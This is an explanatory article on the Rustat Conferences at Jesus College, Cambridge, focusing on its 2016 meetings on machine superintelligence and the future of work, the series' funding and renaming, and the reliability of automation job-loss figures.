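# The Rustat Conferences on Artificial Intelligence at Jesus College, Cambridge

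## What the Rustat Conferences were and how they worked

The Rustat Conferences were a series of invitation-only meetings at Jesus College, Cambridge. They began in May 2009 with a meeting on the economic crisis. At each one, academics spent a day discussing a single public question with politicians, civil servants, executives and journalists, and the college usually published a report afterwards. Subjects ranged from oil to ageing. Three meetings dealt with artificial intelligence (AI). They covered machine superintelligence in June 2016, the future of work in November 2016, and AI and healthcare in January 2019. A meeting on big data in September 2015 was the forerunner of the healthcare conference.

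Big data means data sets so large or so varied that people need special methods to store and analyse them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. Neither kind of machine existed when the conferences met.

### Organisers, guests and format

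Ian White, an engineer who was then Master (head) of Jesus College, chaired the conferences, and Jonathan Cornwell directed them. The Intellectual Forum, a college centre directed by Julian Huppert, took over in 2017. According to the college's *Intellectual Forum* page, it also holds public talks, film premieres and workshops for government departments.

*Past events and reports*, from Jesus College, Cambridge, lists 27 entries between 9 May 2009 and 30 January 2020. There was one conference each in 2009 and 2010, then usually two or three a year, and four in 2019. The number of meetings is slightly higher because one entry covers two discussions of cybersecurity, in February and September 2011. The college seems to have counted those separately, since it called the manufacturing conference that November the fifth in the series.

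The guests held senior positions. Rustat Conferences, the series' old website, lists the accountancy firm KPMG, the builder Laing O'Rourke, BP, Shell and the high-speed rail company HS2 among those at a 2014 meeting on transport and energy. Members of the public could not attend, but the reports were meant to reach them, along with students, alumni and professionals who had not been there.

According to the report on the Future of Work conference, a panel of speakers gave short talks on one part of the subject, and then all the participants could join a roundtable discussion. A rapporteur recorded the discussion and wrote a report on it for publication. From 2017 the organisers also produced infographics. A few meetings lasted more than a day, such as the 2013 conference on cyber technology in finance, which ran over 30 September and 1 October.

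The conference of 30 January 2020, on food, farming and climate change, shows the later format more fully. According to Jesus College's *Jesus College Conference on Food, Farming and Climate Change*, 40 people from universities, government, civil society, industry, finance, law and the media took part. The day began with an overview of population growth and carbon emissions, followed by four discussion sessions. The organisers had also arranged a poll with YouGov, in which nearly a third of respondents put the environment among the country's top three issues, while barely 10 per cent of Britons were eating less meat.

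The write-up of that day includes plenty of disagreement. Some participants wanted carbon labels on food, while others objected that labels shift responsibility from companies to shoppers. But it attributes these views to "one expert" or "one of our speakers", so a reader cannot tell whether a nutrition researcher or a supermarket executive held them. Such a report is decent evidence that someone at the table made an argument, but readers have to check elsewhere whether the argument is good.

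Some conferences have only a short notice. Of the 27 entries in the college's list, 21 have "report" in their titles, including those for all four meetings on big data, AI and work.

### Who paid

Membership fees paid for the series. Companies and individuals could become Rustat members, and KPMG and the recruitment firm Harvey Nash both did so. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Jesus College Perspectives Membership*, which uses the later name of the series, thanks a different set of supporters:

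- Nick Chism, who spent 28 years at KPMG and then became a director-general in the UK government's business department
- James Dodd, who sits on the boards of telecommunications and technology companies
- Robert Marshall, chief executive of the investment company Martlet Capital
- Sheila Kissane-Marshall, a civil engineer and investor in Cambridge start-ups
- Andreas Naumann, a senior executive in finance
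- Staffline, a recruitment and training group

Anonymous membership was also possible, so the published names may not be the full list.

In return, members received an invitation to every conference. They could also attend advisory committee meetings on future topics, suggest speakers and participants, and feature in the reports. Outside organisations could sponsor an individual event or report. The organisers wrote on the college's *Forthcoming events* page, from 2017 and 2018, that they were eager to develop their agenda "in conjunction with Members and Sponsors".

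A member company with a commercial interest in a subject could help put it on the agenda, propose speakers and then appear in the published account. None of the listed benefits gave members control over a report's conclusions, but helping to choose the questions and speakers still gave them influence. *Jesus College Perspectives* describes the conferences as not-for-profit and their independence and neutrality as essential.

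### AI within the series

AI was a small part of the programme. AI or machine intelligence appears in two of the 27 conference titles: *Machine Superintelligence and Humanity* and *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Healthcare*. The Future of Work conference belongs with them because its participants also discussed AI. Several other meetings covered digital technology more broadly, including two on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind bitcoin.

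| Date | Conference | Subject, as the college summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2015 | Big Data | The Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet), individual rights and the idea of sharing |
| 2 June 2016 | Machine Superintelligence and Humanity | Effects on people if machines take over many jobs, and who is responsible if an intelligent machine acts destructively |
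| 22 November 2016 | The Future of Work | Destabilising effects of new technology on individuals and workforces |
| 31 January 2019 | Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Healthcare | AI and big data in healthcare, with participants from universities, industry, government and the National Health Service |

Two of the four meetings took place in 2016 as part of a planned "Technology and AI Focus". The Rustat Conferences website announced that the focus would cover machine learning (methods by which computers learn from data), AI, blockchain and the future of work. All three conferences held that year fitted the plan, with the first blockchain meeting coming between the other two. The next four conferences were about ageing, global mobility, relations between generations, and careers. AI did not appear in a title again until January 2019.

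### Tobias Rustat and the change of name

In 2009 Jesus College named its new conferences after Tobias Rustat (1608–1694), a courtier who served Charles II as Yeoman of the Robes. Rustat had not been a member of the college, but his father had. The college's *Jesus College Legacy of Slavery Working Party Interim Report* (2019) describes Rustat's gifts. In July 1671 he transferred just over £2,030 to the college to buy farms, and the rent paid for scholarships for the sons of dead Church of England clergymen. Another £1,000 bought property whose income supported clergymen's widows. These gifts made him one of the college's largest benefactors before the twentieth century.

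Rustat also invested £400 in the Royal African Company, a slave-trading company, and his name appears on its 1663 charter and on the 1672 charter that refounded it. He served as an Assistant, roughly equivalent to a director, in 1676, 1679 and 1680. According to the historian William Pettigrew, quoted in the interim report, the company transported close to 150,000 enslaved Africans between 1672 and the early 1720s. The working party added that scholars had known about Rustat's involvement for years but the college had never fully acknowledged it.

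The college had set up the working party in May 2019, shortly after the university announced its own inquiry. The interim report went to the college's governing council on 25 November. It mentioned the conferences as one way recent decisions had kept Rustat's name prominent. The report also argued that the college should decide how to use his name without waiting for the inquiry to end, because delay would be ethically problematic and damaging to the college.

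The college renamed the series in January 2020. It first became the Jesus College Conferences, according to *Jesus propose relocation of Rustat memorial following recommendations of legacies of slavery*, an article published later that year in Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper. The college later adopted the present name, Jesus College Perspectives. It attributes the decision to drop Rustat's name to the working party's recommendations. Its *Legacy of Slavery Inquiry update*, published in November 2020, lists the renaming among decisions about places where the college had celebrated him.

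How much of Rustat's fortune came from slavery is disputed. The interim report traced much of his wealth to his career at court, but also cited "significant dividends" from his investment. A church court considered the question when the college sought permission to move his memorial out of its chapel. According to Church Times, the judge accepted evidence that Rustat made no money from slavery until he sold his shares. He found that the case for removal rested on a "false narrative", quoted in The Independent, that Rustat had grown rich from the slave trade and given that money to the college. The college replied that this was irrelevant because it objected to Rustat's active involvement in the trade. It lost the case in March 2022 and decided not to appeal, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Legacy of Slavery Inquiry*. The ruling did not cover the name of the conferences.

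### After January 2020

The food and farming conference was the first under a new name and is the last in the college's list. The Covid-19 pandemic reached Britain soon afterwards. In the college's *Jesuan News* (2021), Huppert described public webinars that had replaced the Intellectual Forum's usual events. In-person events had resumed by the time of the *Jesus College Annual Report 2022* (2022), where Huppert's review of the year covers public talks, a film screening and a one-day workshop on communities in space, but does not mention a Perspectives conference. The pandemic may well be why the meetings stopped, but the college has not said so, and its website still invites people to become members.

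The Intellectual Forum later helped organise other meetings about AI. In 2023 it held the Leaders in Responsible AI Summit with Mission Control, a Los Angeles company that sells software for managing and governing AI systems. Jesus College's *Mission Control to the Intellectual Forum* reports more than 70 attendees from three continents, mostly senior people working on AI policy in companies and the public sector. The agenda covered the labour market, the United Nations' development goals, how policymakers should respond to AI, and what teams could do immediately to use it responsibly. Ramsay Brown, Mission Control's chief executive, said that planning had begun sixteen months earlier, which was before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Huppert thought AI could free people to flourish but might, in an extreme case, contribute to the collapse of civilisation.

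The summit lasted a day, like most Rustat conferences, but consisted of talks and workshops for people already in the field. Mission Control, the commercial partner, had a more prominent role than a Rustat member would have had. It co-hosted the summit, and Brown called the event the first of "our annual series". The college's article on the summit lists the themes, quotes the two organisers and ends with a promotional description of the company's products. It leaves out what the attendees argued about, which is the main thing a Rustat report was supposed to cover.

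A retreat from 29 April to 1 May 2026 is better documented. The Forum organised it with the Gates Cambridge Trust, which funds postgraduate scholarships at the university, and Bridgehouse, which runs a programme for executives. Chief executives and other senior managers attended four seminars, which covered AI and human judgement in decisions, innovation and inclusion, resilience to overlapping crises, and public trust in an age of deepfakes. Gates Cambridge scholars helped lead each seminar alongside more senior researchers and other experts.

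Gates Cambridge's *Shaping the Future Together*, the report that the scholars wrote afterwards, mixes the delegates' experiences with the scholars' own arguments. One delegate had asked the same leading AI model about government policy twice and received entirely different conclusions. The scholars attributed this to randomness in how such models generate text, and the group advised checking answers against several tools. Delegates also said that organisations in fields such as banking and law were largely holding back from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, because they did not yet trust them to be reliable. Elsewhere the scholars wrote that agents' performance roughly halves on whole tasks compared with isolated steps. They cited no study for that figure, so it is hard to know which systems it describes or how long it will hold.

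Like the older conferences, the retreat kept its delegates anonymous in the report. But its guests were all business leaders, who came to Cambridge for three days of seminars, whereas a Rustat conference brought executives together with officials, journalists and academics. The authorship also differed, as some of the scholars who wrote the retreat's report had led the sessions they were reporting on. Parts of the text read more like a continuation of their presentations than a rapporteur's record.

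## The June 2016 conference on machine superintelligence

Machine Superintelligence and Humanity took place on 2 June 2016, less than three months after the computer program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo. He and other AI specialists met about fifty people from fields such as law, history, psychology and theology.

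The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre on threats that could end or cripple civilisation, co-organised and co-sponsored the conference. Two of its founders, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, chaired parts of the day. A third, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, attended. CSER lists the conference among its own workshops, so it was much more closely involved than an ordinary Rustat member. It had already worked with some of the speakers in September 2015, when it helped organise a panel on non-biological intelligence with Price, Hassabis and the entrepreneur Hermann Hauser. CRASSH (2015), a Cambridge humanities research centre, advertised the panel to alumni and guests.

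Nathan Brooker's conference report is now hard to find, but Jesus College, Cambridge's short summary of it, *Machine Superintelligence and Humanity*, is still online. Jonathan Cornwell, the conference director, covers the talks better in a separate article in Jesus College, Cambridge's *One Hundred and Twelfth Annual Report* (2016). He quotes most of the speakers, but he was writing about an event he had organised, and he gets at least one detail wrong. He dates Google's purchase of DeepMind to January 2015, whereas the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2016), a notice for a lecture by Hassabis, gives 2014.

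### The programme

The timetable comes from CSER's *Rustat Conferences*.

| Time | Session | Chair | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.30–10.15 | Introduction | Martin Rees | Hermann Hauser, John Naughton |
| 10.15–11.30 | Creativity and Imagination in Humans and Machines | Margaret Boden | Demis Hassabis, Simon Colton |
| 11.50–13.15 | Human-AI Equivalence and Beyond: Personhood, Consciousness, Values | Murray Shanahan | Tim Crane, Sarah Coakley |
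| 14.15–15.30 | Ethics, Regulation and Governance | Huw Price | Jatinder Singh, Murray Shanahan |
| 15.30–16.45 | Anthropology and Theology in an Era of AGI | Andrew Briggs | Andrew Davison, Timothy Jenkins |

The four main sessions lasted 310 minutes in total, of which 75 were on governance. Existential risk had less time. Naughton, an academic who writes about technology, spoke on "AGI and Existential Risk" during the 45-minute introduction, which also included Hauser's talk on the path from AI to superintelligence. Cornwell doesn't quote Naughton or Hauser.

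That fits what Cornwell wanted from the day, though it may seem odd for a conference that CSER helped to run. He thought that computer scientists had already discussed AI's effects on society at length and that the humanities should join in. The drawback was that nobody on the programme came from government. The Jesus College, Cambridge notice *Machine superintelligence and humanity* mentions political experts among the guests, but the governance session had no speaker whose job was to write or enforce rules.

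### Price's "tipping point"

Rees predicted early in the day that machine learning would eventually give computers human or superhuman capacities. He wanted people to ask in advance what goals those computers would have, who would control them and what humans would owe them.

The college's summary describes a "tipping point" at which, in Price's words, "intelligence escapes its biological constraints", and says that the consequences beyond it may well be unfavourable and irreversible. Price (2016) explained these constraints in an article that October, *We need the best of human intelligence*, which pointed out that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts. A machine has neither limit, so it might become much more intelligent than a person. This is a good reason to think human intelligence is not the upper limit, but it doesn't show how far above us machines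 could get, or how fast, since they have limits of their own, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

Price was also more optimistic than the summary suggests. In the October article, he wrote that AI might solve practical problems that defeat human brains. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison to humanity setting off into space in a fleet of giant ships. The ships have to be safe and the passengers need food, but somebody also has to work out where the fleet is going. He had similarly said at the conference that AI might have many possible destinations and that people might get to choose only once.

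In February 2016 Hassabis told The Guardian that anything like human-level general intelligence was "still decades away", in an interview quoted in Hot Air's *Google's artificial intelligence expert hopes his machines won't take over the world* (2016). He accepted that some risks already deserved attention, but not science-fiction scenarios in which machines get rid of their creators. Price wrote in October that most AI specialists thought human-level machine intelligence was more likely than not within the century.

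Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Hassabis, attended the conference, now works to a much shorter timescale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by the company's researchers, describes AGI as a concrete target for leading AI organisations within the next decade and examines possible routes from there to superintelligence. This is a target rather than a forecast, and companies sometimes miss their targets, but the step that Rees and Price were asking people to prepare for in 2016 is now part of the company's plans.

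### AlphaGo and creativity

Cornwell calls Hassabis's talk a catalyst for the rest of the meeting. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to gain territory and influence. Hassabis said that all the computers on the planet could not check every possible game in a million years.

AlphaGo overcame this with neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. One network, trained initially on strong human players' games, gave a probability to each possible next move, so the program could concentrate on the promising ones. Another estimated which side would win from a given position. The program then played out possible continuations before choosing a move.

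During the March match, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, against centuries of accepted practice, and went on to control the centre of the board. Hassabis explained that the move gave up territory, at least temporarily, for influence. He said it had changed how top players thought about strategy, and described the program as showing a kind of "intuition" or "imagination".

The move is strong evidence that a program can find good ideas its makers never gave it. Whether it shows imagination depends on how the word is defined. Hassabis, who had studied memory and imagination as a neuroscientist, told Cornwell during the breaks that imagination was the key to making choices, because people create scenarios and then select an action. AlphaGo meets that definition fairly easily. But it did not have to experience anything to compare positions, and most people would expect a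 being with an imagination to experience something.

Engineers could inspect AlphaGo's calculations, so Cornwell overstates the problem when he writes that a human observer cannot check its choices. But the calculations did not provide a reason that a Go player would recognise.

Hassabis has remained interested in imagination. In her introduction to a conversation with him published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jennifer Aaker, a professor there, said she was drawn to him more by his dissertation on memory and imagination than by AI.

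Cornwell does not quote the other two people in the session, Boden, a cognitive scientist, and Colton, who works on computational creativity. Both spoke on the subject again that November, at a workshop described in The Human Mind Project's *Creativity and the Mind* (2017). Drawing on the workshop, *Creativity and the Mind* uses collage as an example. It says that a computer could combine twenty random pictures, but that making an interesting collage requires a grasp of visual principles. It adds that Arcimboldo, the sixteenth-century painter who built portrait heads out of fruit and vegetables, had powers of visual comparison that computers could not yet approach.

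That example is now out of date, because image generators can produce an Arcimboldo-style head from a one-line description. Better pictures do not settle Colton's question of what stops people from seeing software as creative, since a viewer can admire a picture and still credit the programmers, or the artists whose work the software learned from.

### Consciousness and values

Crane, a philosopher of mind, was reluctant to talk about human-machine intelligence until people had worked out how their own intelligence and consciousness operate. AlphaGo poses a problem for this view, because its makers built a very strong player without settling what human intelligence is. The view is more convincing about consciousness, because a program's results in a game do not show whether it feels anything, and without a theory of consciousness it is hard to say what would.

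Crane and Shanahan also publicly debated whether artificial consciousness is possible. Gayne reported in *Can we make machines that feel?*, an article in Varsity, that the organiser had expected a "fireside chat". Some 2,100 people registered interest on Facebook, and the event moved to a hall with 500 seats. The question is still open. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, a February 2026 essay on superintelligence and human dignity, the philosopher Nayef Al-Rodhan asked what moral status advanced machines should have.

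Coakley, a philosopher of religion, was more concerned with how anyone could give a machine good values. She warned against relying on consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its results. She asked how people could "value-load" machines if ethics is instead about forming a good character, as another tradition holds.

Coakley's question is a serious problem for anyone hoping to program a machine to pursue a list of good outcomes. It is less of a problem for a machine that learns from examples and correction, which is roughly how people acquire good habits. Even then, a machine that has learned to behave kindly may not be kind in her sense, because virtue includes having the right motives.

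### Who is responsible when a machine causes harm

Singh, a Cambridge computer scientist, opened with a joke. Peter Glazebrook, a retired law fellow of the college, had summed up the legal problem to him as "who do you sue?" Singh gave two reasons for taking the question seriously. Things will go wrong, and the people harmed will need to know who is responsible. Developers who know they could be liable will also probably take more care.

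The World Economic Forum's *Who should we blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* (2015) uses the example of a driverless tractor to show the difficulty of assigning blame. Farmer A tells the tractor to sow seed in Farmer A's field, but it sows Farmer B's instead. If Farmer A gave proper instructions and had no further precautions to take, a claim of negligence against Farmer A would probably fail. Farmer B might have a case against the manufacturer, but the arguments would be complicated.

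Machine learning makes the problem worse, because negligence depends partly on what somebody should have foreseen. The Prindle Institute's *Establishing Liability in Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of AlphaGo, whose choices surprised the people who built it. Nobody can sue an algorithm either. One answer is to treat the system as a product and make its producer responsible for how it works, which gives the injured person someone to sue. Producers can object that they are paying for behaviour they could not predict. Singh's second reason is a fair reply, because the producer is usually best able to test the system before selling it.

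Lawyers have not settled the matter since. Nanyang Technological University (2025) described it as still an open question whether liability should fall on the programmer, the manufacturer or the AI system itself, with courts in Singapore and elsewhere trying different answers. The European Union has moved towards the product approach. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law.

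Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, raised the other main question in the summary, which was about jobs. He expected AI to threaten white-collar work too, and gave the example of legal clerks who search case law for barristers. AI could already search such documents efficiently. That is only one task within one job, so it is weak support for his claim that a decline in human work is "inevitable". The college held a conference devoted to the subject in November.

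### Anthropology and theology

The last session was as long as the one on governance. Briggs, a physicist with an interest in theology, distinguished intelligence from wisdom and asked whether a machine could become wise by reading scripture or Shakespeare. He thought emotions were integral to wise decisions and was unsure what it would mean for a machine to be kind. Jenkins, an anthropologist, expected human concerns to shape AI however advanced it became, and wanted more attention to AI's effects on military innovation, the media and the social life of groups.

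Davison, a theologian, reached a similar conclusion by drawing on St Bonaventure, a thirteenth-century philosopher who wrote about a craftsman making something that could know and love its maker. Bonaventure thought this possible because a made thing resembles its maker. Davison inferred that AI would carry human assumptions and values, and that its likeness to people should worry us more than its differences. He added that Jewish, Christian and Muslim believers need not be troubled by non-human intelligences, as their traditions already included some, such as the golem, the artificial man of Jewish folklore.

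AlphaGo had just given Davison's audience a reason to doubt his argument. It learned from human games and then played in a way that experts had ruled out. His argument works better for the chatbots that followed, which learn both grammar and human prejudices from enormous quantities of human writing.

If he is right, it is not enough for machines to copy people. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, written some time after the conference, Price and his fellow philosopher Karina Vold argued that safety requires machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. They wanted AI to aim for the moral high ground and avoid "the troughs in which many of us spend some of our time". They also discussed a new difficulty this creates, which is that a machine with better values than ours might have to enforce them, and people would then lose some of their freedom to act badly.

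### What came of the conference

No policy document or academic paper appears to cite Brooker's report. By contrast, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence to the House of Commons science and technology committee in spring 2016, and the committee referred to it in its October report on robotics and AI. Cotton-Barratt was answering the committee's questions, whereas the Rustat conference was an invitation-only discussion with no officials on the programme, so it was unlikely to have the same effect.

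Cambridge soon had a better-funded home for the subject, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It launched in October 2016 with Price as academic director and a ten-year, £10 million grant, according to *AI* (Armstrong, 2017), an interview with the centre's executive director. According to Jesus College's *Artificial intelligence myth and reality*, the speakers at the centre's first major conference, in July 2017, did include a government minister, Matt Hancock, who was then responsible for digital policy, and the college's Intellectual Forum was a partner for the second day.

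The June conference also led to a separate series at Jesus College, Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity. Its director was John Cornwell, a writer who edited the college's annual report and already ran the Science and Human Dimension Project. Rustat Conferences lists several books that came out of that project's earlier conferences, including *Consciousness & Human Identity*. The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists its grant for the new series as $195,421, for August 2017 to July 2019. The aim was to bring the humanities and religious traditions to bear on the development of AI, and to teach people in those fields more about machine learning.

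John Cornwell planned three invitation-only conferences, each with an accompanying collection of essays. The first was on AI in science-fiction films and literature. The second, the Singularity Summit, was to cover imagination, memory, consciousness, agency and values. The third was to be about whether machine intelligence would improve or diminish people's moral and spiritual lives and make societies better or worse. The announced themes did not include regulation.

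The blog Top Trends has an attendee's account of the two-day Singularity Summit. The attendee was surprised by how many serious AI researchers avoided technology outside work, with simple phones or none, and no social media. Most of the post lists remarks without naming the speakers. One person thought that people in the arts feared there was nothing unique about humans, while scientists and engineers feared that there was. Another said that robots would not take over "because they couldn't care less". The second remark is not very reassuring, because a machine with the wrong goal can do damage without ambition, which is why Rees had asked about goals and control in 2016.

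## The November 2016 conference on the future of work

The Rustat Conferences returned to the subject of jobs on 22 November 2016, less than six months after Shanahan had called a decline in human work inevitable. The conference report contains the most specific predictions of any Rustat report on AI, but it misstates what several of its numbers mean.

### Sessions and participants

Rustat Conferences' *Rustat Report on the Future of Work*, the college's introduction to the report, lists what the five sessions covered:

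- what history can teach us about the future of work
- work in the gig economy, where people take on individual jobs, often through an app
- the "second machine age", in which machines take over mental as well as physical tasks, and whether robots threaten work and wellbeing
- how organisations can combine human labour with digital labour (software that does office tasks previously done by employees), and whether people still control the technology
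- the government's view of the future of work, and work-life balance

The participants came from government, universities, companies, think tanks and the press. They included Iain Walsh of the Department for Work and Pensions, Cambridge law professor Simon Deakin, and Stephen Cave, executive director of the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Uber's policy manager also attended, less than four weeks after the company lost an employment tribunal case over its drivers' rights.

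History is mostly reassuring about the long run. Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, had reviewed the evidence a year earlier in a lecture to the Trades Union Congress, published by the Bank for International Settlements. About half the UK population was in work, much as in the early nineteenth century, despite more than two centuries of labour-saving machinery. Machines displace workers, but they also make goods cheaper, which leaves people money to spend on other things and creates work supplying them. But the new work may take decades to arrive, too late for some of the workers displaced. Haldane said that workers did not appear to have shared in the early gains of the Industrial Revolution.

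### Robots, software and jobs

The report divides AI into embodied AI, meaning robots, and disembodied AI, meaning software. The distinction is useful because software can spread much faster than robots. A company can copy a program to a thousand offices overnight, but it has to buy, install and maintain a thousand robots.

Physical tasks are also difficult to automate because they are more complex than they look. KPMG's *Rise of the humans* (2018), a collection whose first paper dates from 2016, summarises a well-known explanation by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Machines struggle to handle objects with dexterity and to tell them apart in cluttered surroundings. Software can read contracts without these skills, but hairdressers and street sweepers need them, so their jobs are fairly safe.

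That argument has held up well, but Frey and Osborne's other reassurance, that creative work is hard to automate, has not. KPMG's examples of creative workers were landscape photographers and classical musicians, and software can now produce pictures and music on request.

The report also argues that jobs change more often than they disappear, and gives the example of the bank cash machine. In KPMG's version, cash machines took over simple transactions, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers spent more of their time selling complicated products, and the total number of bank staff rose in the 1980s and 1990s. Online banking later removed much of the reason to visit a branch, and banks closed thousands of them, so we can't infer from the cash machine how later technologies will affect jobs.

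Legal clerks are another example. Shanahan had used them in June to show that white-collar work was under threat, but KPMG used them to make the opposite point. Software made it cheaper to search documents before a trial, judges became more willing to allow such searches, and US demand for clerks and paralegals rose slightly between 2000 and 2013. Similarly, in the first year after the 2016 paper, KPMG's clients were automating tasks but rarely whole jobs.

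In the report, KPMG described four ways of combining human and digital labour. A "leveraged professional" can be a less qualified person who uses software to do the work of a fully qualified one, such as a paralegal giving advice at a lawyer's level. A "connected worker" could be a surgeon learning a technique from the world's leading specialist. In another model, professionals make the same judgements much faster with a machine's help. In the fourth, the "digital worker", software can replace the person altogether, for example in a call centre.

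The session's question about control is a good one, even though these models all sound orderly. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Automation, AI and the future of jobs* (2018), the researcher Stella Pachidi described more than two years inside a telecommunications company. Salespeople there had relied on their own knowledge of clients before the company began using an algorithm to tell account managers which customers to contact, when, and what to offer. Pachidi worried that such workers would come to see customers only in the algorithm's terms and stop experimenting. She and her colleagues also found workers who fed an algorithm false data to reach their targets, which left managers with worse information despite the more sophisticated system.

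### Can the law keep up?

The report worries about "legal lag", the tendency of law to fall behind technology. Deakin argued that the law can adapt.

Uber's dispute with its drivers supports both of them. In October 2016 the tribunal decided that the drivers were "workers", a legal category that entitled them to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The law adapted without new legislation, because the judges could apply a definition that Parliament had written in 1996, before taxi apps existed. But Uber appealed, and the drivers waited more than four years until the Supreme Court ruled against the company in February 2021.

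Software that manages people is a harder case. Companies now use it to hire staff, allocate tasks, assess performance and decide whom to dismiss. Atkinson and Sackley (2025) argued in *Regulating for the future of work*, a University of Southampton policy brief, that the UK had no targeted regulation of these systems and that its patchwork of laws struggled to protect workers. Britain has since created a Fair Work Agency, which is responsible for enforcing the minimum wage and standards in the employment agency sector, according to *Contingent workforce*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Such an agency can make existing rules work better, but it can't fill gaps in the law.

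Deakin's claim is at least partly testable. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Digitalisation and the Future of Work* describes a later project at his research centre, which set out to code countries' employment laws as data and estimate their effect on jobs as work became more digital. Ewan McGaughey, another researcher at the centre, went further than Deakin and told the business school that laws, not new technologies, cause unemployment. He pointed out that 42 per cent of UK jobs became redundant after the Second World War, yet social policy maintained full employment. This shows that a government can manage a large change in the labour market, but it is a weaker guide to AI, because in 1945 people knew which jobs were ending and roughly when.

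The conference did not settle whether governments should tax robots, pay a universal basic income or encourage shorter working hours. One argument for a robot tax is that British employers pay National Insurance on wages but not on software, which gives them a reason to prefer software. McGaughey favoured taxing the owners of robots. But it is hard to define a robot for tax purposes, since a spreadsheet also replaces clerks. A tax could also prevent growth, as a tax on cash machines might have prevented banks from opening so many branches.

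A universal basic income would give everyone a regular payment whether or not they worked. Finland tested a limited version in 2017 and 2018 by paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. Their wellbeing improved and they worked slightly more than a comparison group. This is evidence against the fear that people would stop looking for jobs. But such a small trial can't show how a country would pay for a national scheme, especially if there were far fewer wages to tax.

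The average British working week had fallen from 50 hours to around 30 in a century, according to Haldane. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week. People have taken much of the benefit of higher productivity as income rather than shorter hours, and it is not obvious that AI would change that preference.

### Where the numbers came from

According to the report, 66 per cent of UK jobs are at risk. It later gives the share as about 50 per cent, and elsewhere a figure of 15 million jobs in 20 years. It also equates 130 million knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) with 47 per cent of US employment.

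Most of these figures trace back to Haldane's lecture, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), or *Disruptive technologies* (2013) by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm.

| Figure in the report | Probable origin | What the source measured |
|---|---|---|
| 66 per cent of UK jobs | Haldane | Either the probability above which a job counted as high risk, or the medium-risk and high-risk groups added together |
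| About 50 per cent of UK jobs | Haldane | The 15 million jobs below, as a share of all UK jobs |
| 15 million UK jobs in 20 years | Haldane | Jobs that machines might be able to do at some point in the next few decades |
| 130 million knowledge workers | McKinsey | The amount of work, worldwide, that software might be able to do by 2025 |
| 47 per cent of US employment | Frey and Osborne | The share of US jobs in occupations at high risk of automation, with no fixed date |

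Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations. The 47 per cent is the share of US workers in occupations where the model gave a probability of automation above 70 per cent. It concerns what would be technically possible. *Robots and the future of your job* (2016), which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published three weeks after the conference, quotes the study's warning that it made "no attempt to estimate the number of jobs that will actually be automated". Cost, regulation or public resistance could prevent a company from using a machine that works.

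The Bank of England applied the same method to Britain. It multiplied the number of people in each occupation by the probability of automation, so 100,000 people in an occupation with a 60 per cent probability would add 60,000 to the total. The total was up to 15 million jobs, just under half of UK jobs according to Full Fact. The Bank also sorted jobs into low, medium and high risk, with roughly a third of employment in each group. The conference report includes figures of both 66 and 50 per cent without explaining that they probably come from the same exercise.

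Haldane said that up to 15 million jobs "could be at risk" and added that such projections might be far too pessimistic. KPMG's 2016 paper, which cites a newspaper article about the lecture, misreports this as an estimate that automation "will eliminate" 15 million jobs within 20 years. Journalists made the same mistake. When Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, repeated the estimate that December, the Daily Mail's headline was "Bank Chief: Robots to steal 15M of your jobs".

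The American figure is impossible. If 130 million workers were 47 per cent of US employment, the country would have about 277 million people in work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 152 million in November 2016, when the total population was about 323 million. The error came from combining a worldwide number with an American percentage. KPMG's *Employees* (2016), a separate paper for businesses, explicitly gives a global figure of 240 million knowledge workers. It also wrongly describes 100 million knowledge workers as a third of the world's jobs, although by its own figures they would be closer to 4 per cent.

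KPMG's *Rise of the humans* contains the conference report's main figures almost word for word, including the impossible one. KPMG attributed these figures to "proponents of this vision", meaning people who expected robots to cause great disruption, and gave reasons to doubt that mass unemployment would follow. The conference report leaves out that qualification.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, published earlier in 2016 by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, had given a much lower estimate, finding that 9 per cent of jobs across 21 countries were highly automatable. It based this estimate on the tasks that individual workers did, since two people with the same job title may do quite different work. The lower figure would have fitted the report's own argument about cash machines much better.

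### Employment since 2016

The forecasts were for 2025, which has now passed. About 31.8 million people were in work in the UK in late 2016, according to the Office for National Statistics, and about 34 million in 2025. In the United States the total rose from 152 million to roughly 163 million. Both populations had grown, but the share of people with jobs hardly changed, at about three-quarters of working-age adults in Britain and just under 60 per cent of everyone over 15 in the United States.

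This rules out a large net loss of jobs by 2025. It does not show that the original studies were wrong, because they estimated what machines could do and did not account for new jobs. Even as the report interprets it, the British figure of 15 million covers a period that has about ten years left.

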